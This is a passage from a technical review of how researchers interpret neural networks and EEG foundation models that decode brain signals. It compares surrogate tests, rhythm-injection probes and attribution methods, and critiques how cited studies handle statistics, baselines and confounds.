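For grasping, FBCSP, which relies on band power, performed at about chance, so band power was nearly useless, but the voltages still carried some information. For pouring, both band power and the voltages were informative.

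Behncke and colleagues first applied the amplitude perturbations to the deep ConvNet and got maps they describe as "rather noisy-looking". They then added noise to the voltages and correlated it with the change in output, which gave clear maps. For pouring, the network responded mainly to signals from the back of the head, about 3.1 and 3.7 seconds into the video. For grasping, the response covered more of the scalp and began abruptly at about 4.75 seconds, when viewers could first tell whether the robot would succeed. Someone who saw only the amplitude maps might have concluded that the network had learned nothing physiological.

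The researchers also argue that the network behaved like rLDA because the two decoders did well on the same people. Their accuracies correlated at 0.91 for pouring and 0.51 for grasping, whereas the network's correlations with FBCSP were below 0.3 and not significant. This is weaker evidence than the maps. In the grasping task, FBCSP's scores were so close to chance that the differences between people were probably mostly noise, which could not correlate strongly with the network's accuracies. The p-values also fit sample sizes of 10 and 24, but the tasks had only 5 and 12 people, so the analysis seems to count each person twice, once per time window.

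### Known patterns in synthetic signals

Nobody knows exactly which features a real recording contains, so it helps to test networks on artificial signals with known features. Rodriguez, He and Tan (2023), in *The potential of convolutional neural networks for identifying neural states*, generated signals that alternated between two states differing in only one pattern at a time, and added 1/f noise at many strengths. A ConvNet received the raw signal, and a support vector machine received the power in 12 frequency bands. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over noise levels.

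| Difference between the two states | Band-power classifier | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Beta and gamma power | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Unequal rise and fall of beta waves | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Length of beta bursts | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sharpness of beta waves | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Gamma bursts tied to theta phase in another channel | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gamma bursts tied to theta phase in the same channel | 0.52 | 0.73 |
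| Phase shift between two channels | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The comparison somewhat favours the ConvNet. Rodriguez and colleagues kept the version of the network that scored best on the validation data during training, and they seem to report its score on the same data. This could explain the 0.02 difference in the first row, but not the gap between 0.96 and 0.50.

The band-power classifier did better than chance on the sharpness of beta waves because sharp waves also change the spectrum. A triangular wave is a sum of sinusoids at odd multiples of its frequency:

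$$\cos(\omega t) + \tfrac{1}{9}\cos(3\omega t) + \tfrac{1}{25}\cos(5\omega t) + \dots$$

A 25 Hz triangular wave also has power at 75 Hz, 1/81 as much as at 25 Hz. A network that detects sharp beta waves could therefore produce a high-gamma peak in a perturbation map, even if the recording contains no separate gamma rhythm. Band-power checks can thus produce false matches as well as miss features.

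Rodriguez and colleagues also decoded movement from electrodes in the thalamus of eight people with tremor. The ConvNet scored 0.80 and the band-power classifier 0.74, but the researchers could not identify the features behind the difference. They point out that some set of features can always close such a gap, because one can feed the trained network's own features to a simpler classifier, but describing those features in words is much harder.

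### Scrambling phase while keeping power

A surrogate recording keeps some properties of the original and randomizes the rest. To test for features beyond band power, researchers keep the power spectrum and randomize the phases. If they did this separately at each electrode, they would also destroy the relationships between electrodes. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, avoided this by adding the same random phase $\varphi(f)$ at every electrode $e$:

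$$\tilde{X}_e(f) = X_e(f)\, e^{i\varphi(f)}$$

The differences in phase between electrodes stay the same, and so does the power that any spatial filter with weights $w_e$ extracts:

$$\Big|\sum_e w_e \tilde{X}_e(f)\Big|^2 = \big|e^{i\varphi(f)}\big|^2\, \Big|\sum_e w_e X_e(f)\Big|^2 = \Big|\sum_e w_e X_e(f)\Big|^2$$

FBCSP should therefore make nearly the same predictions for a surrogate as for the original. A network that does much worse on surrogates uses something other than average band power.

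That could still be band power at particular moments. Suppose a 10 Hz rhythm grows and shrinks every two seconds:

$$\big(1 + m\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.5\,t)\big)\cos(2\pi \cdot 10\,t)$$

This signal is the sum of three steady sinusoids at 9.5, 10 and 10.5 Hz, and their phases determine when the rhythm is strong. Scrambling the phases moves the strong periods or flattens them. The shallow ConvNet follows band power during a trial, so it could fail on phase-scrambled surrogates even though it receives only log power.

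Wang and colleagues found in *EEG-FM-Audit* that phase scrambling lowered the scores of all four foundation models on all four datasets. On imagined hand movements, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect decoding, fell by 0.290 for NeuroGPT and 0.010 for NeuroLM. NeuroGPT's kappa had been at most 0.290, so scrambling left it no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the models use the signal's timing.

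Their surrogates don't support this conclusion, because they replaced the phases at all electrodes with one random set instead of adding it to the existing phases. All electrodes then oscillate in step. If a 10 Hz rhythm has an amplitude of 2 µV at two electrodes but opposite signs, a filter that subtracts one electrode from the other outputs 4 µV before the replacement and nothing after it. Even FBCSP would probably fail on such recordings.

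Randomizing the phases also changes the distribution of voltages. A recording with a few large spikes turns into one with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and a network could respond to that difference alone. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, solved this with an algorithm that starts from a random shuffle of the recording and repeats two steps:

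1. Replace the Fourier amplitudes with those of the original recording and keep the current phases.
2. Replace the largest value with the largest value of the original, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.

Each step slightly undoes the other, so the final spectrum is only approximately right. But in a simulated test that should have produced 5% false alarms, the new algorithm reached that rate after about seven rounds, while an older method produced 66%. The review *Surrogate time series* extends the algorithm to several channels.

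### Access, encoding and reliance

Avramidis and colleagues used surrogates of this kind to test BIOT, LaBraM, CBraMod, CSBrain and REVE. They first asked whether each model's architecture can access a signal property at all, then whether the model encodes the property and whether its predictions rely on it. For example, BIOT cannot access the phase within each piece of the signal, while REVE can but could lose it in later layers.

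The researchers kept all five models frozen and trained only linear classifiers on their internal activity. The movement data were 1,805 trials from 20 people in PhysioNet-MI, a dataset with four classes of imagined movement. The clinical data were 374 ten-second windows from four people in the Siena seizure dataset.

In the surrogate test, a linear classifier had to distinguish real recordings from surrogates. Because the surrogates' spectra only approximately match the real ones, Avramidis and colleagues ran the same test on a baseline that received only spectral power. REVE and LaBraM clearly distinguished the two kinds of recording. BIOT did slightly better than the baseline, and CSBrain and CBraMod did no better. The last two models also received the raw signal, so they had access to phase but did not encode it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

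The success of REVE and LaBraM doesn't prove that they encode the shapes of waves, because they may have detected that surrogates also have steadier power over time than real EEG. Success also doesn't require encoding the phase at any given moment. *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026) cites a result in which amplitude could be recovered from frozen models but phase could not, with a phase cosine of at most 0.22, where 1 would be perfect.

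### Injecting rhythms

To test for rhythms, Avramidis and colleagues added a narrowband oscillation in the delta, theta, alpha or beta band to the movement recordings. Its power ranged from one hundredth of the power already in that band (−20 dB) to about three times as much (+5 dB). They then used a linear classifier to identify the band from the change in the model's activity. They scaled all changes to the same length so that the classifier could not rely on their size.

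REVE and LaBraM identified the band from much weaker injections than the other models did. CSBrain and CBraMod did badly with weak injections, especially in the theta and alpha bands, but better in beta. The test measures sensitivity under favourable conditions, since the classifier receives the difference between the activity with and without the injection. A classifier in ordinary use has no clean copy of the recording to subtract. Like the noise in the perturbation maps, the injected oscillation was independent at each electrode, unlike a real rhythm.

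An earlier study had found that foundation models mainly encode the aperiodic component. In *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models*, Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave LaBraM, CBraMod and CSBrain artificial five-second, single-electrode signals, each combining a 1/f background with one spectral peak. They varied one property of the signals at a time and tried to predict it from the models' last layer with linear regression.

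The predictions were good for the slope and overall level of the background but poor for the frequency of the peak. The power of the peak was predictable at 10 Hz but became less so as the frequency rose to 50 Hz. Kommineni and colleagues attribute this to the way the models learn. A model trained to fill in hidden pieces of EEG with the smallest squared error reduces its error most by getting the strongest components right, which are the background and the slow waves. This explanation applies less directly to LaBraM, which predicts codes rather than voltages.

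Part of the decline with frequency may come from how the artificial signals were generated. The formula in the paper adds the peak's power to the background, but FOOOF, the software that generated the spectra, multiplies the background by a factor. If the background falls as $1/f^{1.5}$, this multiplication gives a peak of the same nominal height about 11 times ($5^{1.5}$) less power at 50 Hz than at 10 Hz. The better results for beta in Avramidis and colleagues' test also suggest that sensitivity does not simply decline with frequency, although identifying a band is a different task from predicting a rhythm's power.

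*BrainCodes* (2026), which presents another foundation model, compared the two kinds of information directly by adding either a burst of one of four rhythms or white (flat-spectrum) or pink (1/f) noise to 512 segments from PhysioNet-MI. With the strongest injections, linear probes identified the rhythm with an accuracy of 0.95 for BrainCodes and 0.88 for REVE. For the type of noise, BrainCodes reached only 0.76, compared with 0.99 for CBraMod. Foundation models can therefore encode strong rhythms well, but a model that does so may encode spectral slope less well.

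The bias matters for movement decoding because the aperiodic component also carries information about the person's identity, which can displace information about the task.

### Injecting seizure patterns

A model can identify a rhythm and still make predictions that don't respond to it sensibly. To test this, Avramidis and colleagues trained a linear seizure classifier on each frozen model, then took recordings that contained no seizure and added one of two patterns typical of seizures to a group of neighbouring electrodes. One was a rhythm that slowed from 10 to 3 Hz as it grew. The other was a spike followed by a slow wave, repeated three times a second. As a control, they added pink noise of the same power.

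The table shows the change in predicted seizure probability. Specificity, shown with its standard error, is the average response to the two seizure patterns minus the response to noise.

| Model | Slowing rhythm | Spike and wave | Pink noise | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | +0.113 | +0.097 | −0.053 | 0.158 ± 0.018 |
| BIOT | +0.069 | +0.053 | −0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.071 |
| CSBrain | +0.114 | +0.053 | +0.044 | 0.040 ± 0.013 |
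| CBraMod | +0.036 | +0.080 | +0.040 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| LaBraM | +0.131 | +0.055 | +0.115 | −0.022 ± 0.039 |
| Spectral power only | +0.117 | +0.103 | +0.083 | 0.027 ± 0.025 |

Only REVE clearly exceeded the spectral-power baseline, and its advantage came entirely from its response to noise. Noise lowered the seizure probability REVE predicted but raised the baseline's, while the two responded about equally to the seizure patterns (on average, 0.105 for REVE and 0.110 for the baseline). LaBraM, which had done well on the tests with scrambled phases and injected rhythms, responded more to noise than to the average seizure pattern.

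These numbers come from only four people. The rough 95% interval for specificity is 0.10 to 0.22 for REVE and −0.05 to 0.11 for the baseline, so REVE probably scores higher, but the size of the difference is uncertain. BIOT's interval, −0.15 to 0.30, is too wide to support any conclusion.

### Swapping electrode positions

Physiology predicts where a rhythm should appear as well as what it should look like, so a model also needs the position of each electrode. Avramidis and colleagues tested this by giving the models the wrong electrode positions while leaving the voltages unchanged. They left out CBraMod, which has no position codes to swap.

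They trained a linear classifier on the imagined movements with correct positions and tested it with swapped positions. The table reports balanced accuracy in percent, and chance is 25%. The last column gives the size of the change in the model's activity relative to that of the original activity.

| Model | Correct positions | Swapped positions | Points lost | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
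| REVE | 45.5 | 34.0 | 11.5 | 0.71 |
| CSBrain | 44.0 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 0.89 |
| LaBraM | 35.4 | 34.3 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| BIOT | 27.6 | 27.5 | 0.1 | 0.59 |

LaBraM lost little accuracy even though its activity changed more than REVE's, which is evidence that it encodes electrode labels but hardly uses them. BIOT's result is uninformative because its accuracy was already near chance.

REVE, CSBrain and LaBraM all ended up at about 34%, which suggests that a classifier can reach this level without correct position codes. LaBraM was only slightly above this level before the swap. Location could still have affected its predictions, because by default the researchers joined the activity for all electrodes into one long list in a fixed order. The linear classifier could therefore tell which part came from C3, whatever label LaBraM had received. The swap tests only whether the model's position codes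 matter. REVE's drop may also be partly due to unfamiliar input, because its training never paired signals with the wrong coordinates.

Another test measured how strongly the electrodes influence one another inside a model. The researchers added weak white noise to one electrode at a time and recorded how much the activity for every other electrode changed. In REVE and LaBraM, the activity changed much more for nearby electrodes than for distant ones, with correlations between influence and distance of −0.83 and −0.81. The other three models showed little or no such pattern. Volume conduction makes neighbouring electrodes the best source for filling in a hidden piece of signal, so one would expect a model to learn this pattern. REVE's coordinates may produce some of it without training.

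CSBrain lost 10.4 points when its region labels were wrong, even though the influence between its electrodes hardly depended on how far apart they were. A model can therefore rely on location without organizing its activity like a map of the scalp.

These results all come from linear classifiers trained on frozen models. Training the whole model on a task could bring out information that a linear classifier cannot extract from the frozen model, or make the model rely on different features.

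### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A network's map can fail to show the expected rhythm for four main reasons: the explanation method failed, the architecture cannot capture the feature, the network is using a confound, or it has found a feature that nobody predicted. Researchers should test these in roughly that order, because a new feature is the most interesting possibility and the easiest to claim by mistake.

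A planted rhythm can test the first two explanations together. The researcher shuffles the labels of the real recordings so that nothing in them predicts the class, then weakens or strengthens alpha at C3 in one class by about as much as movement would. After training the same architecture on these recordings, the researcher applies the same explanation method. If the network decodes the planted rhythm but the map does not show it, the method has failed. If the network stays at chance, it cannot learn the feature from that amount of data. Jeon and colleagues' filters, which accidentally passed only frequencies below 1 Hz, would have failed this test.

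Explanation methods need a harmless control as well. In *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) altered the amplitudes of recordings in two ways while keeping the phases. One version removed the spectral peaks and kept only the smooth background, and the other flattened the background. As a sham control, they also took the signal through the Fourier transform and back without changing its spectrum. The sham made no difference to most networks, but the foundation model BENDR fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, which is chance. BENDR also scored 50.0% on the two altered versions. Without the sham, those scores would have looked like evidence that it depended strongly on the spectrum.

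If the network can learn the planted rhythm and the method finds it, the real network must be using something else, or the real recordings may lack the expected effect. Bindra and Panwar train new models on the altered data to check whether information is missing or the original model just didn't use it. If a new model can decode the flattened spectra, the altered data still contain information that the original model did not use.

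The researcher still has to tell a new brain feature from a confound. Surrogates and voltage perturbations can narrow down what the network responds to. The researcher can then define the candidate explicitly, give it to a simple classifier, and check whether it recovers accuracy that known features do not, such as the missing fifth in *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*. Recovering that accuracy shows that the feature predicts the label, but a confound would do so too. A new brain feature should also remain after the researcher removes eye and muscle signals, and it should appear in new people recorded with a different task design.

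| Explanation | Network decodes the planted rhythm | Map shows the planted rhythm | Real accuracy without eye, muscle and stimulus differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed explanation method | Yes | No | Uninformative |
| Feature out of reach | No | No | Uninformative |
| Confound | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| New feature | Yes | Yes | Holds, also in new people |

This procedure applies to a mismatch in Bindra and Panwar's own results. They trained EEGNet to tell imagined left-hand from right-hand movement in PhysioNet-MI, and it reached 74.4%. Flattening the background left it at 73.9%, and they conclude that the network hardly needs the aperiodic component. But removing the peaks left it at 73.7%, so it hardly seems to need the alpha and beta rhythms either. The deep ConvNet gave similar results. The shallow ConvNet, which has to use log power, lost 3.8 points without the peaks.

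The method is probably not at fault, because the sham alteration did not reduce accuracy and the researchers' simulations recovered the differences they had planted. EEGNet can also use amplitudes, since flattening the background lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 50.2% in distinguishing waking from sleep. The peaks and the background may each carry enough information about the hand to make the other unnecessary. Or the network may use something that depends on phase, which both alterations preserved.

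Testing EEGNet on Prichard and Theiler's surrogates could distinguish between these possibilities, because the surrogates keep the whole spectrum but scramble the phases. If accuracy stayed near 74%, average band power would be enough. If it fell towards 50%, the network would depend on timing, such as a slow voltage shift or a brief drop in alpha. Eye movements would then be the next thing to check, because in PhysioNet-MI the target appears on the side of the screen that matches the hand.

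## Turning attribution maps into frequency and brain-location maps

The perturbation method described earlier runs the network hundreds of times per trial. An attribution method needs only one or a few passes to score how much every voltage in a recording contributes to one output. One second of EEG from 62 electrodes at 250 Hz yields 15,500 scores. These scores aren't tied to frequencies or brain locations, so researchers have to convert them before comparing them with physiology. They also need to check whether the scores depend on what the network has learned, because some popular methods produce much the same map for a network with random weights.

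### How attribution methods assign scores

In the formulas below, $S$ is the output for one class before the softmax, and $x_j$ is the voltage at one electrode and one moment.

Gradient saliency is the size of the gradient, $|\partial S/\partial x_j|$, and measures how strongly the output $S$ responds to a small change in the voltage $x_j$.

Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the voltage, $x_j\,\partial S/\partial x_j$. In a linear network with weights $w_j$, saliency gives $|w_j|$, while gradient times input gives $w_j x_j$, which is how much the output would fall if the voltage were set to zero. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, usually all zeros, to the real input, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two inputs. The scores add up to the difference in output between the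 real input and the baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a unit's score $R_j$ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $c_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The total score stays the same from layer to layer.

DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it distributes the difference between the network's activity on the real input and on a reference input. This helps with saturated units, whose gradient is zero even when their activity is far from its reference value.

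GradCAM computes its map at one convolutional layer, usually the last. It averages the gradient over each of the layer's feature maps $F_k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k F_k)$. It then stretches the result to the size of the input, which blurs it.

### Why scores over time hide a rhythm

In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network by hand, so that they knew how it worked, to distinguish oscillations of about 1 Hz from those of about 4 Hz. One filter in its first layer passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another passes those above. The network then sets negative values to zero and averages the result. Integrated gradients highlighted regularly spaced moments in the signal, which made it hard to tell that the network was measuring frequency. When the researchers scored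 frequencies instead, only the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component received a score. For a sinusoid of amplitude $a$, the score is $ab/\pi$, where $b$ is the first-layer filter's gain at that frequency.

The same problem arises with alpha. A 10 Hz rhythm reaches a peak or a trough every 50 ms, at different moments in each trial. If a network measures power, its attribution scores are high at every peak and trough, and averaging over trials smears them out. Electrode scores are also hard to interpret, because volume conduction mixes signals from many sources at each electrode.

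### The change of domain

*EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) converts the scores without changing or retraining the network. It represents the voltages as a weighted sum of components, $x = Wz$. The components are sinusoids for frequency maps and the activities of brain sources for location maps, where $W$ describes how strongly each source reaches each electrode.

A small change in component $z_i$ changes every voltage $x_j$ by $W_{ji}$ times as much. By the chain rule,

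$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}$$

With gradient times input, the score of a voltage is $A_j = x_j\,\partial S/\partial x_j$, so the gradient equals $A_j/x_j$. Substituting this and multiplying by $z_i$ gives the score of the component:

$$A_i^z = z_i \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{A_j}{x_j}$$

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline follow the same formula, because a straight line from zero to $z$ corresponds to a straight line from zero to $x$. With LRP, component $i$ contributes $W_{ji}z_i$ to the voltage $x_j$, so it receives the fraction $W_{ji}z_i/x_j$ of that voltage's score. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues had already derived this LRP version for the Fourier transform in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023).

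A recording of four samples is enough to see the formula at work. At 40 samples per second, it covers one cycle of a 10 Hz rhythm, and its components are a constant $c$, a 10 Hz cosine of size $a$, a 10 Hz sine of size $b$ and a 20 Hz oscillation of size $d$:

$$x_n = c + a\cos\frac{\pi n}{2} + b\sin\frac{\pi n}{2} + d\,(-1)^n$$

Let $c = 1$, $a = 4$, $b = 2$ and $d = 0$. Suppose the network's output is the squared amplitude of the 10 Hz rhythm, $a^2 + b^2 = 20$. In terms of the voltages, this is $\left[(x_0 - x_2)^2 + (x_1 - x_3)^2\right]/4$. Integrated gradients gives the following scores.

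| Sample | Voltage $x_n$ | Score $A_n$ | $A_n/x_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the time-domain scores, the first sample appears ten times as important as the last, although the network only measures the size of the rhythm. To convert the scores to frequency, we multiply the last column by each component's waveform, add up the products and multiply the sum by the component's size. The constant gets $1 \times (2 + 1 - 2 - 1) = 0$, the cosine $4 \times (2 + 2) = 16$, the sine $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$ and the 20 Hz component 0. The cosine and sine make up the 10 Hz rhythm, so it gets all 20 points.

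### Voltages near zero

The formula divides by the voltage, and a 10 Hz rhythm crosses zero 20 times a second. In principle, the ratio stays finite near these crossings because a score proportional to the voltage shrinks along with it. But at exactly zero, a computer has to evaluate 0/0. Vielhaben and colleagues set this ratio to 0 and add a small constant to the denominator to keep the calculation stable.

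If we raise the constant in the example from 1 to 2, the voltages become 6, 4, −2 and 0. The last ratio should still be −1, but the rule sets it to 0. The constant then receives 2 points and the 10 Hz rhythm only 18, although the network still ignores the constant. The total is still 20, so checking it would not reveal the error.

This may have affected one of Vielhaben and colleagues' own results. For a network that classifies heartbeats, they found that the mean of the signal received the highest score in 44.3% of the test recordings. They concluded that the network relied on the mean rather than on the features cardiologists use. They had padded the heartbeats to equal length, and if they padded with zeros, the rule could have shifted some of the score to the mean.

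For gradient-based methods, researchers can avoid the division by adding the inverse transform as the network's first layer and computing the gradient with respect to $z$. For other methods, the division can fail. GradCAM's scores do not shrink with the voltage, so dividing them by a voltage near zero produces huge values. DeepSHAP, one of the four methods that Shama and colleagues convert, uses random training recordings as references instead of zeros. Its scores depend on the difference between each voltage and its reference, so dividing by the voltage itself is not strictly correct.

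### A baseline for a missing rhythm

Attribution methods with a zero baseline can give misleading scores for event-related desynchronization. The evidence for a right-hand movement is a weak alpha rhythm at C3, but an input of zeros has no rhythm. Suppose a network's output for "right hand" is minus the rhythm's power at C3. In the first section's invented example, this power is 8 µV² at rest and 2 µV² during movement. On a right-hand trial, the output is −2 and the baseline's is 0, so integrated gradients give alpha a score of −2. Alpha then looks like evidence against the movement, although its weakness is the reason for the prediction. If the baseline instead contains the resting rhythm, the score is −2 − (−8) = +6. Kechris and colleagues note that working with components makes such baselines easier to build, for example by filtering out one component and leaving the rest.

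Gradient times input has a different problem with the shallow ConvNet, whose classifier receives log power. Raising all voltages by 1% raises log power by about 0.02, regardless of the starting power. If the output is minus log power, the scores therefore add up to −2 on every trial, whether alpha power is strong or weak.

Shama and colleagues use a zero baseline for integrated gradients and keep only the positive scores in their summaries. This is less of a problem for seizures, which add rhythms to the EEG, but with movement data it could remove desynchronization from the map. The perturbation maps avoid this because they show whether the output rises or falls as amplitude increases.

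### Other transforms

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes two tools that search for important frequencies by masking parts of the spectrum. FreqRISE uses many random masks, and its maps are often noisy. FLEXtime learns one mask over a set of frequency bands, but it assumes the signal's frequency content stays constant over time. That assumption fits a sustained movement better than a brief one followed by a beta rebound.

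Kechris and colleagues' version of integrated gradients works with any transform that is differentiable and reversible. They applied it to a seizure detector after separating the EEG into statistically independent components. In the recording they show, the component with most of the epileptic activity received the highest score, and the components with muscle activity received almost none. To test the ranking, they kept only one component and measured how much the predicted seizure probability changed. It changed by 0.07 on average when they kept the top-ranked component, compared with 0.44 for a random one. They warn that a poorly chosen transform can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

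### Planted signals

Vielhaben and colleagues tested their conversion on a network that detects which of four frequencies are present in a signal. With little noise, 94% of the positive score went to the correct frequencies with LRP, integrated gradients or gradient times input, compared with 51% for plain saliency. Part of this advantage comes from the factor $z_i$, which is zero for any frequency missing from the signal, whether or not the network would respond to it.

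A second test is more convincing because the researchers knew which feature the network relied on. They added low-frequency noise to recordings of people saying "zero" and trained a network to recognise spoken digits. The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. The scores over time looked similar to those of a normal network, apart from the silent stretches before and after the word. The frequency scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

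Shama and colleagues simulated 400 EEG recordings, each with one active source at a random place in the brain. The source oscillated in the delta-theta, alpha, beta or gamma band, and five networks, including EEGNet, LaBraM and CBraMod, learned to identify the band. After the attribution maps were converted into frequency maps, the band with the largest positive score was correct in 94% to 100% of recordings, depending on the network and the attribution method.

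This result was nearly guaranteed. The recordings apparently contained little activity outside the correct band, so the factor $z_i$ kept the scores of the other bands low. An untrained network would probably have done almost as well. A harder test would put all four rhythms into every recording and make the label depend on only one.

To map location, the researchers estimated the activity of about 5,500 sources with sLORETA, a standard algorithm, and found the centre of the highest-scoring 5%. This centre was in the correct brain region, out of five, in 59.5% to 69.2% of recordings, compared with 20% by chance. LaBraM with integrated gradients did best. On average, the centre was about 3 cm from the true source.

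The source's location was unrelated to the label, so it could not help the networks predict the label. The test therefore measures whether the map finds the active source, not whether it shows what the network uses. sLORETA might do equally well without a network or attribution scores, but Shama and colleagues do not report that comparison. Any error in sLORETA's estimate also carries over into the brain-location map, and 32 electrodes cannot determine the activity of thousands of sources.

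### Seizures and autism

Shama and colleagues also applied EEG-PRISM to recordings from 124 people with seizures that begin in one part of the brain. The networks distinguished two-second stretches with and without a seizure correctly 86% to 88% of the time. Delta and theta scored highest, which fits the clinicians' reports, 43% of which mentioned theta and 35% delta. However, EEG amplitudes are largest at low frequencies, and the formula multiplies by amplitude, so slow rhythms would tend to score highly anyway.

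The same multiplication also weakens their argument that the frequency domain is more informative than the original voltages. Their evidence was that scores were far more unevenly distributed across frequencies than across voltages. On the seizure data, their measure of unevenness was 215 for frequencies and 4 for voltages. But the EEG spectrum is itself very uneven, so a network that treated all frequencies alike could produce a similar contrast.

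The region with the highest score matched the clinicians' judgement of where the seizure began about 50% of the time, although the networks were not given the seizure locations. Random guessing among the five regions would be right 20% of the time, but the regions were not equally common. Seizures began in the right posterior region in 45 of the 124 people, so always choosing that region would be right for 36% of them, which is still less than EEG-PRISM achieves. It is again unknown how often the region with the strongest seizure activity would match the clinicians' judgement, with no network involved.

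The evidence on autism is weaker still. The networks classified resting EEG recordings from 87 autistic people and 90 controls. LaBraM performed best, classifying 66% of people correctly, while the other four networks classified 53% to 62% correctly. Delta received higher scores in correctly classified autistic people, and alpha received higher scores in correctly classified controls. Shama and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier research.

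The review *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* (Martelli, Colella and colleagues, 2026) describes a commonly reported profile in which autistic people have more delta, theta, beta and gamma power and less alpha power. A difference in almost any band would fit some part of this profile, so it would have been hard for the result to be inconsistent with it. The reviewers found only 11 studies that had applied explanation methods to EEG in autism. The studies' designs varied too much for the reviewers to combine their results statistically, and they call the field preliminary.

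### Randomizing the weights and labels

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network has learned something else. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested 12 attribution methods for this. They randomized either the network's weights or the labels, recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

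They used simulated EEG, so they also knew where the signal was. In one task, the classes differed in the timing, sign or source of a brief voltage change. In another, the classes differed in the frequency band of a short burst. In a third, the source was in the left hemisphere for one class and the right for the other. The noise was stronger than the signal at every level they tested, so a map that copied the input would not have done well.

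Saliency often located the signal accurately, but its maps hardly changed after randomization. This is worrying because saliency was the most common method in the 33 earlier EEG studies the researchers reviewed. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two variants that treat negative values differently, had the same problem. DeepLIFT did best overall, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input.

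GradCAM also passed the randomization tests and was the most accurate method for location, although its accuracy fell quickly as noise increased. Its maps were too blurred to locate brief events. It cannot produce a scalp map from the later layers of most EEG ConvNets, because an early spatial filter has already combined the electrodes.

The randomization tests probably favour methods that keep the sign. If two maps are both large during the burst and small elsewhere, but their positive and negative values are arranged differently, their correlation can be near zero. Their absolute values correlate strongly because both maps show the same burst. Saliency maps are usually absolute values, whereas DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input keep the sign. Some of saliency's failure may therefore come from discarding the sign rather than from the gradient itself. The perturbation maps estimate signed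 gradients with respect to amplitude, so they do not necessarily share this weakness.

The burst task also doesn't show whether a method can identify the right frequency. The correct answer was the time window and electrodes in which the burst appeared, and a method could have found both without providing any information about the frequency band.

### Checking scores against the output

Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, compared seven interpretation methods on real EEG. They trained EEGNet and another small ConvNet to decode imagined movement (BCI Competition IV 2a), responses to errors, and driver drowsiness. Their sensitivity test replaced a short stretch of voltages at one electrode with zeros and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this 100 times per recording and correlated the changes with the scores the interpretation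 method had assigned to the replaced stretches. Their deletion test removed the highest-scoring voltages first and tracked how quickly the predicted class's probability fell.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT had median correlations between 0.4 and 1. Saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation were mostly near 0, no better than random maps. Cui and colleagues explain this with a linear model, where replacing a voltage with zero changes the output by $w_jx_j$. The first four methods compute this product, while saliency gives only the size of the weight. The tests therefore measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing a voltage. They do not show how well saliency measures the effect of small changes.

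| Method | Map changes after randomization | Predicts the effect of removing voltages |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Little | Mostly no better than random |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Little | Mostly no better than random |
| Gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Not tested | Yes |
| GradCAM | Yes | Not tested |

Even the better methods failed on some recordings. For drowsiness, the correlations were consistently between 0.8 and 1 with the longest stretches, but for imagined movement they ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in one of the two networks. In one recording, removing the electrode with the highest score raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.60 to 0.98. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend reporting test results alongside each individual map.

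One of their examples shows that a map can pass these tests and still lead to a doubtful physiological conclusion. For an imagined tongue movement, EEGNet's map highlighted electrodes P1 and POz, which the researchers describe as closest to the tongue area. But the tongue area lies low on the side of each hemisphere, while POz is on the midline towards the back of the head. A rhythm recorded at POz is more likely to come from the visual or parietal cortex.

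Replacing voltages with zeros also creates unfamiliar inputs, just as removing a frequency band does. *Beyond Accuracy* measured this effect in foundation models. Setting the electrodes over the task's expected brain region to zero lowered the accuracy of one model, BrainOmni, by 12.0 percentage points on average, while removing those electrodes from the input lowered it by only 3.8. Most of the first drop evidently came from how the model handles zeros rather than from the missing information. Deletion tests can therefore exaggerate how much a model depends on a region. Ma and Wang use a similar test, covering the highest-scoring parts of the input step by step, so the same objection applies to their results.

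### Comparing methods and models

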